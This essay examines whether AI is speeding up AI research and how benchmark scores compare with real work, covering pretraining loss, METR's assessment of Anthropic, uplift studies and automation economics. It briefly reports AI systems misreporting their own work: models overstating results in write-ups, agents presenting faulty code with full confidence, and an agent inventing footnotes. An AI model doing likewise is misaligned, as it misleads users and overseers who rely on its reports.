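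Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. As the technology improves, each chip does more research, so R = c × A^η. The exponent η measures how strongly better technology raises research effort. Putting this into the first equation gives

g = δc^λ × A^(λη − β)

Growth speeds up as the technology improves if λη is greater than β. If λη is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

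For example, let λ and β both be 1 and suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes a year. If η is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 5.8 years. Infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which can't happen in reality. If η is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and ten take about 20 years. A small difference in the exponent η can therefore separate runaway growth from a gradual slowdown.

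Research also includes tasks that only people can do. When AI speeds up everything else, people spend all their time on those tasks, which then set the pace. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*. If half of all research work is human-only and every task is indispensable, unlimited AI can at most double the output, because the researchers can at most put twice as much effort into the half that remains. The limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little work on others. In Tadepalli's model, the most that a fixed number of researchers can achieve, compared with working without AI, is

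(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of research work that AI can do and σ measures how well tasks substitute for one another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

| Share of research AI can do | Limit if tasks can't substitute (σ = 0) | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 366-fold |

In this model, an acceleration therefore lasts only if the human-only share of research shrinks quickly enough and each chip gets better quickly enough at the tasks AI can already do. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. If AI can do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the company only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

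Tadepalli estimates both from past data. For the human-only share, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work, more than three times as fast as a lasting acceleration requires. Each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the required 2 times. Growth becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of this happening, since the data are too noisy and come from the past.

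The efficiency estimate matters most, and published figures for it differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that costs fall 13-fold a year. If better methods caused all of that fall, efficiency would improve about three times as fast as the requirement. But costs also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits.

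The estimate for the human-only share is probably too optimistic, because a task's length is not all that makes research hard. METR's November report found that AI systems do worse where success depends on judgment, and they may not improve at such tasks even as they complete longer software tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, which could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking.

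### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models, which companies usually keep secret. The figures appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next, so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

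overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next piece.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
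| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because each doubling of computing power normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing power should make the line flatten. The exact ratio is uncertain because few of the 13 models came out after February 2026. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

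The data refute the idea that pretraining had stopped working, as Raschka pointed out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) on the day the data appeared. It is much less clear that they show a lasting acceleration, or that AI caused it.

One alternative explanation is that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then quickly trained larger models on the chips it had meanwhile accumulated. gw (2026) suggests this in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, and points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described its spring 2026 model, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud arrived at about the time of the break. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but holds that any rival should have to explain the break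 better.

This fits the first part of the record well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If those flat years and the steep drop are part of the same trend, the average rate since GPT-3.5 is the better guide. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would take 12 to 16 months to fall from 0.76 to the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, compared with five or six months at the rate since February.

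The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve might also come partly from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. The *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into pieces, also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it couldn't have produced a drop in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

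If better pretraining were speeding up AI as a whole, broader measures should show it too, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break at the same time. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that a model's score depends on its pretraining loss and on how well it uses a longer written answer. OpenAI's models have improved on these two factors in different proportions at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its reports.

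Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reached a compatible conclusion from his company's models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* explains that loss measures only what a model has learned before reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss. Reinforcement learning may therefore have produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025, and pretraining a larger part of those in 2026, while overall progress continued at about the same rate. That would resemble the stacked S-curves of Ge and colleagues, and the loss data alone would then be a poor reason to expect faster progress overall.

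Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's account of OpenAI's steep drop, since Anthropic had neither a long stall nor a sharp recovery. Still, problems specific to OpenAI can't easily explain why Anthropic's loss also fell somewhat faster.

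The companies could also slow the trend on purpose. Pachocki proposed that they agree on shared limits for measures such as loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica notes Anthropic's objection that companies would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning, or spend the time finding better ways to train.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

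The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

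METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the new pace was 1.9 times the old (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

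METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can see a benchmark trend but has to take METR's word that the rest of the evidence supports its conclusions.

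The LessWrong critic nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation of the trend in November 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024): each company had sped up only once. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The frontier seems to have accelerated twice because OpenAI led the field after its jump and Anthropic led after its own. If the second jump had come on top of the first, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 jump, because the agents of that time weren't good enough, so perhaps they don't deserve credit for a similar jump a year later. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both.

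METR's own figures give this some support, since the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also agrees with nostalgebraist that something other than AI assistance probably helped start the acceleration, but they disagree about what has kept it going.

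Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Kaplan says it hardly affects loss, yet Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. A one-time jump alone also fits Anthropic's unreleased models badly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models fits quite well if the line afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. That increase in slope would be smaller than METR's estimate but still a real acceleration.

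The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further within a year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

### How much AI helps the researchers

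If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence.

Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, progress can double only if methods improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling output by adding only labour takes nine times as much labour. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra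 raises her estimate to about ten times.

Cotra means that everyone at the company would think, read and type ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many employees. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, close to her estimate. But METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey on a related question provided little evidence, partly because few people had answered and partly because people are bad at judging such things. Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to its starting point. If AI had made progress only 1.4 times as fast, methods would need to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise about threefold.

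A better way to measure the effect is to give researchers different models and time them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

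METR assigned the models at random, so the result doesn't depend on what the participants thought of them. But it compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. Four improvements of this size would multiply to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers. But the task suits AI unusually well because anyone can measure how long a program takes to run, and it is a different kind of work from choosing which program is worth writing.

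Epoch AI tested something closer to that in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

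Fable 5 nearly doubled the researchers' speed at one task and almost completely failed to replace them at another. Whether a tenfold speed-up is possible under these conditions depends on how well research tasks substitute for one another, which is measured by σ. In Tadepalli's model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to be able to do at least 90% of research work if every task is indispensable, but only 59% if σ is 0.61.

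## From test scores to real work

According to step 4 of the argument, a model that does well on tests would also do well in an office or a laboratory. People who share METR's chart often take this for granted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that their posts tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart only covers software tasks. When researchers have directly compared tests with real work, models have usually done much worse at the real work. The best-known estimate of the gap, a factor of 33, probably exaggerates it. It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing, because very few people have measured the same real work for long enough.

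### How tests differ from work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are limited to clean tasks with a definite end because their makers want to run them quickly and often. Suppose a manager asks someone to "sort out the March invoices". In a benchmark, the instructions would name the invoices, define an error and specify which file to hand in, and a program would compare that file with the right answer. In an office, the employee has to know things nobody has written down: that the finance team changed its software in February, that one customer always pays late, and that the manager mainly wants to keep that customer happy. A program also can't check whether the customer stays.

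Background knowledge makes a big difference to people too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR had outside contractors fix a few problems in its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who normally maintained the code. The task times behind METR's chart also come from people without inside knowledge. A four-hour task on the chart may therefore be comparable to one a regular employee would finish in 13 to 48 minutes.

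Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI examined coding benchmarks made from real projects and found that some of the tests are too strict. Developers wrote them to check one specific change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. The problem descriptions can also be unclear, because people wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions.

### Why training favours checkable tasks

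Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scored attempts. Suppose a developer wants to score a million. If each automatic test costs a tenth of a cent, the scoring costs $1,000. If experts charge $100 an hour and spend half an hour on each attempt, the scoring costs $50 million and takes about 250 years of full-time work.

For some tasks, even an expert has to wait to see how well they did. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. A model can't practise this a million times if each result takes a year to arrive.

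Developers can use another AI model as the judge, which is cheap and fast. METR's *Research Update* (2025) treats the quality of such judges as an important open question. If the judges are good enough, models could improve at open-ended work through the same kind of practice they use for programming. If the judges have a consistent bias, such as one toward long reports, the model being trained learns to write long reports.

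So far, AI seems to have improved most on tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024 on three measures, but it notes that these concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good place to measure the gap between test scores and real work, because a program can check whether code works but people still have to decide whether they want it. In August 2025, METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored the results in two ways. For automatic scoring, METR ran the original developer's tests, which the agent hadn't seen. For *holistic* scoring,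 METR's staff read the code and decided whether the project could use it as it stood.

The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and found none that the project could use without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and two had other problems that made the code hard to read or maintain. One of the four also didn't do what the task required.

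METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each submission that passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Across all 15 submissions, the average was 42 minutes. These estimates suggest the agent could still have saved some work, but they are rough, and METR's staff made them without asking the projects' developers. In the terms of step 5, the agent could assist a developer with these tasks but couldn't replace one.

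These projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards, and METR used a simple agent, so an agent with better tools on a less demanding project would probably have done better. The sample was also very small. In a more convincing later study (METR, 2026), four developers who maintain three widely used projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder) reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

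The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, reports that the share they would have accepted was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to achieve the change's main purpose.

Maintainers also disagree with each other and change their minds, which could make agents look worse than they are. To correct for this, METR had maintainers review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and measured agents against the acceptance rate for those. If, hypothetically, a maintainer accepted 70% of those changes and 35% of an agent's, the agent would score 50%. Even after the correction, about half of the agents' passing changes were unacceptable.

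The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't claim that the result reveals a fundamental limit. An employer could get better work from the same agents by having someone comment on it, but would then still need that person.

### Judging research

Design decisions and research involve much more judgment than writing code does. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in their November 2026 report because AI would need to do them to automate AI research. Models had to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. They also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance.

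The models did improve at designing tests. METR rated recent models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR, but the improvement would still be substantial for one year, though from a very low level.

The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise good research ideas. The model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each. In August, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

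With only 92 pairs, someone guessing would typically score within about 5 points of 50% and would occasionally score 60%, so the November results don't show that models got worse. They do suggest that the large gains in mathematics and programming that year had little effect on this ability.

Weak judgment also makes it harder to use models as judges in training. If a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability *p* and errs at random, the number of comparisons that training needs grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)². With a judge that is right 77% of the time, training needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as with a perfect one, and with a judge that is right 60% of the time, it needs 25 times as many. If the mistakes follow a pattern, more comparisons don't correct them.

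Agents have also tried whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose results had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Here too, the agents could do the technical work but fell short on the research, though two projects are too few to establish a failure rate.

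In another example, from OpenAI's work on scientific software, agents rewrote BamSurgeon, a program that plants artificial mutations in DNA data so that scientists can test their methods of finding real ones. According to The Decoder, the new version processed a stretch of DNA in 27 seconds instead of 1,610 and was more accurate. This was a well-defined task with an existing program to compare against. But across several such projects, the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence.

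### Work that people pay for

Two benchmarks made from paid work give very different impressions. One is GDPval, whose judges compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks, the best score at the time. GPT-5.4 reached 83% the following March.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, came out a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, product animations, video games and data charts. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as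 the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded at 2.5% of the projects.

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The longer projects in the Remote Labor Index explain only a little of this gap. Given GPT-5's 3.6-hour time horizon, METR's formula predicts a success rate of 37% on seven-hour tasks, the average length in GDPval, and 28% on 11.5-hour tasks, a typical length in the Remote Labor Index.

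The type of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects end in video, sound or a 3D model, and an agent has to watch or listen to the result to notice mistakes. The freelance projects are also scored more strictly. GDPval's judges choose between two pieces of work, whereas a freelance client needs the whole project, and the agents often handed in incomplete work or files that wouldn't open.

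The 2025 scores on the Remote Labor Index come from agents much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But they show that a high score on office documents can reveal little about other computer work. Both benchmarks also leave out important parts of a job. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the instructions so that the model had to work out more of the context itself.

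In February 2026, an employee of Epoch AI tried a less rigorous but more realistic test, giving agents three tasks from the job.

- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable numbers. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about survey results that the employee supplied. Even after two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, the draft had so many small errors that the employee would rather have started again.
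- Two agents had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy the text at all. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text and then made up the footnotes.

The employee found copying the article the dullest of the three tasks, and one of the agents could hardly start it. The employee estimated that AI had a 10% chance of succeeding at the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. The employee expected the odds to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

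The website forecast assumed that agents would be able to do tasks that take about a day by the end of 2026. They passed that point months ago, so the forecast of 10% now looks too low. But in Hong's tests, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have the best data on real work, because their employees give agents thousands of tasks and can see the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents do such tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, where an agent watches a model's training for signs of trouble, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

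Agents' success rate ranged from 25% to 79% within one company, on work that outsiders would all call AI research. Agents also needed more help as tasks got longer. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes when it calculated success rates. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain, for example, a reported success rate of 46% could mean that anywhere from 37% to 57% of all tasks succeeded. Outcomes are probably hardest to classify for open-ended tasks, which matter most for step 4, so the published figures may be least informative about those tasks.

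Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research is not accelerating significantly from end to end. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. This is much more cautious than METR's conclusion about Anthropic a month later, though the companies may differ in how good their models are as well as in how they measure progress.

### Testing the factor of 33

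Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to check whether METR's chart describes real work. METR had not measured the latest models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, his estimate for OpenAI's model was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and his estimate for Google's model was 41 times the horizon at Google.

The horizons can be calculated from another comparison in the same essay. Naam puts the horizon of the best models of early September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying these by 33 and 41 gives benchmark-based estimates of 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

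The ratios of 133 and 177 are less informative because they compare each company's own model with the best model from any company. Most of the increase from 33 to 133 therefore comes from switching models. If Anthropic had the best model, the right comparison would be with work inside Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not published such detailed data.

Even the ratio of 33 compares quantities that differ in several ways, including whose working time they are based on. If OpenAI measures a task by how long its own employees would take, and outsiders would take 5 to 18 times as long, then 12 minutes for an OpenAI employee corresponds to 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The ratio then falls from 33 to between 2 and 7. This correction depends on METR's small experiment with its own software, and OpenAI's employees may not have the same advantage over outsiders.

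Choosing 80% reliability also increases the ratio. Real work includes some tasks that fail whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Some of Naam's critics have raised this possibility. If 10% of tasks are like this, the agent must succeed at 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the others to succeed at 80% overall. Its odds of success on those other tasks must then be 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With GPT-5's value of 0.8 for *β* in METR's formula, this makes the horizon 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, times shorter. The table gives the results for other shares.

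| Tasks that fail whatever their length | Reduction in 80% horizon | Reduction in 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 15% | 5.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 19% | 42-fold | 1.8-fold |

If 19% of tasks failed for such reasons, that alone would make the 80% horizon 33 times shorter, but it would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half. If 20% failed for such reasons, the agent could not reach 80% reliability, however short the tasks.

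OpenAI's figures suggest something like this is happening. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at roughly two hours, about eleven times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was only about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same proportion holds for the benchmark-based estimate, it rises from 6.6 hours at 80% reliability to about 36 hours at 50%, and its ratio to the real-work horizon falls from 33 to about 17. This calculation is rough because the figures may cover different mixes of tasks.

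Whether those failures should count against the agent depends on their cause. If nobody could have completed the tasks, the agent did no worse than an employee would have, and a fair comparison would leave them out. If the agent failed because it didn't understand what its user wanted, or wrote code that no one would accept, these are the failures that step 4 leaves out, and Naam is right to count them. METR's study of rejected code suggests that such failures are common.

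METR's scale is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated a possible error of a factor of 2.3, which would turn 33 into anything from 14 to 76. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty hardly changes in the range that includes horizons of 9 and 12 minutes. If real work is similar, a fairly small gain in ability could take an agent from a horizon of 10 minutes to one of 30, so a large ratio need not mean a large difference in ability.

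These corrections overlap, so applying all of them would probably shrink the gap too much. Other considerations suggest a larger gap. OpenAI's employees choose which tasks to give to an agent, and they are unlikely to bother with tasks it has no hope of doing. Unlike staff at an accounting firm, they also know the models extremely well and have access to large amounts of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some of them use up to $23,000 worth a day on coding agents.

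A several-fold gap at 50% reliability therefore seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a precise number. OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about how to interpret this.

### A constant lag or a slower trend

If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor, the gap only delays replacement. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years at seven months. Someone who agrees with the rest of the argument could accept all of Naam's figures and move the predicted date from, say, 2028 to 2030.

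If open-ended work follows its own slower trend, the delay is much longer. Reaching a month of full-time work at 80% reliability from OpenAI's 12 minutes takes 9.7 doublings. That happens in the autumn of 2029 if the horizon on real work doubles every 3.6 months, and in 2036 if it doubles every year. To get there by the end of 2031, it would have to double about every six months.

Naam thinks the trend is slower because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than METR's chart implies. But the chart implies only about one doubling in four months, and the table above shows that a small change in the share of hopeless tasks could easily hide that. People also give better agents vaguer or more difficult projects, so an agent's success rate at a given task length can stay the same or even fall as the agent improves. METR's tasks don't get harder in this way from model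 to model.

The study of rejected code is consistent with Naam's data. daily.dev reports that code quality, as judged by maintainers, may be improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this was one of the study's weaker findings. The November results on *TASTE* showed no improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further and describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

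Developers also have financial reasons to concentrate on work that is easy to check. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs who earn around $70,000. Multiplying workers by pay gives $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. Software is also much easier to score. The incentive would weaken once agents could do most programming, since the remaining money would be in other professions.

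The evidence for a constant lag is partly indirect. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use, though far shorter than those for software, grew at about the same rate. But the computer-use tests also have checkable results, so they don't show whether the lag stays constant when success is a matter of judgment.

More direct evidence comes from the agents' code and from METR's test-design tasks. In 2025, METR saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and code quality. It thought that these lagged behind the core of the program but might be improving as fast. On the test-design tasks, agents went from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it in a year. Neither observation provides a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

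## When doing the tasks replaces the worker

The fifth step of the argument is that if AI does as well at real work as on tests, and can do most of the tasks in an ordinary office, employers will stop paying people to do them. This is likely where the work is one separable task whose results are easy to check or hardly worth checking, as in much of translation. In most professional jobs, it will happen only if AI can do the whole job. Until then, employers will still need someone to do the remaining tasks, which may become more valuable.

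### Which tasks AI takes

Economists often study automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over particular tasks instead of whole occupations. Gans describes two opposing effects in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. *Displacement* means machines do work people used to do. *Reinstatement* means innovation creates new tasks at which people are relatively better. Cheaper production can also raise demand, which increases the need for people in tasks that machines can't do. In the past, the effects that create work have made up for displacement overall. But Growiec (2021) points out in *Automation, Partial and Full* that the model assumes some tasks will always need people and that new tasks will need them at first. If AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person, reinstatement would stop helping workers.

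A job disappears completely only if AI can do all of its essential tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as *τ* essential tasks drawn at random. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks, it can do the whole job with probability *β^τ*. For a job with 20 essential tasks, that probability is 12% when AI can do 90% of all tasks and 82% when it can do 99%. Whole jobs would therefore become automatable late and quite suddenly.

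The assumption that tasks are drawn at random is doubtful. If the last 10% of tasks were all plumbing and nursing, they would protect plumbers and nurses but no office workers. Nearly everyone would be protected if those tasks were instead ones that almost every job requires, such as learning from last month's mistakes.

Workers' pay after automation depends on which tasks remain. The economist David Autor (2024) compares air traffic controllers, whose median pay in 2022 was $132,250, with school crossing guards, who earned $33,380. Most controllers could do the guards' job, but the guards couldn't do theirs, so controllers are scarcer. Gans, drawing on Autor's work with Neil Thompson, applies the same reasoning to automation. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so pay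 can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most expert task instead, more people can do the remaining work, so employment can rise while pay falls.

### From 90% to 100% of a job

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If AI takes over tasks that filled a share *s* of a worker's time, each unit of output takes 1 − *s* as much of the worker's time as before, so output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). At 50% the worker produces twice as much, at 90% ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times as much. At 100% the formula divides by zero, because no worker is needed. AI therefore increases a worker's output more and more until it replaces the worker, and the increase is greatest just before that point.

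Checking AI's work makes the gain much smaller. If AI takes over 90% of the work but checking that part takes a fifth as long as doing it did, each unit of output still needs 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 of the original time. Output per worker then rises 3.6-fold instead of tenfold.

Whether employers keep all these more productive workers depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, *ε*. If productivity rises by a factor of *A*, wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, competition cuts the price to 1/*A* of what it was. Customers then buy *A^ε* times as much. Since each worker produces *A* times as much, employment changes by a factor of *A^ε*/*A*, or *A*^(*ε* − 1).

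| Share of time AI takes over | Output per worker | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 29% fewer | 41% more |
| 90% | 10 times | 68% fewer | 3.2 times as many |
| 99% | 100 times | 90% fewer | 10 times as many |
| 100% | no worker needed | none | none |

The last column shows that employment in an occupation can rise until automation reaches 99% and then disappear, so a long boom is poor evidence that the occupation is safe.

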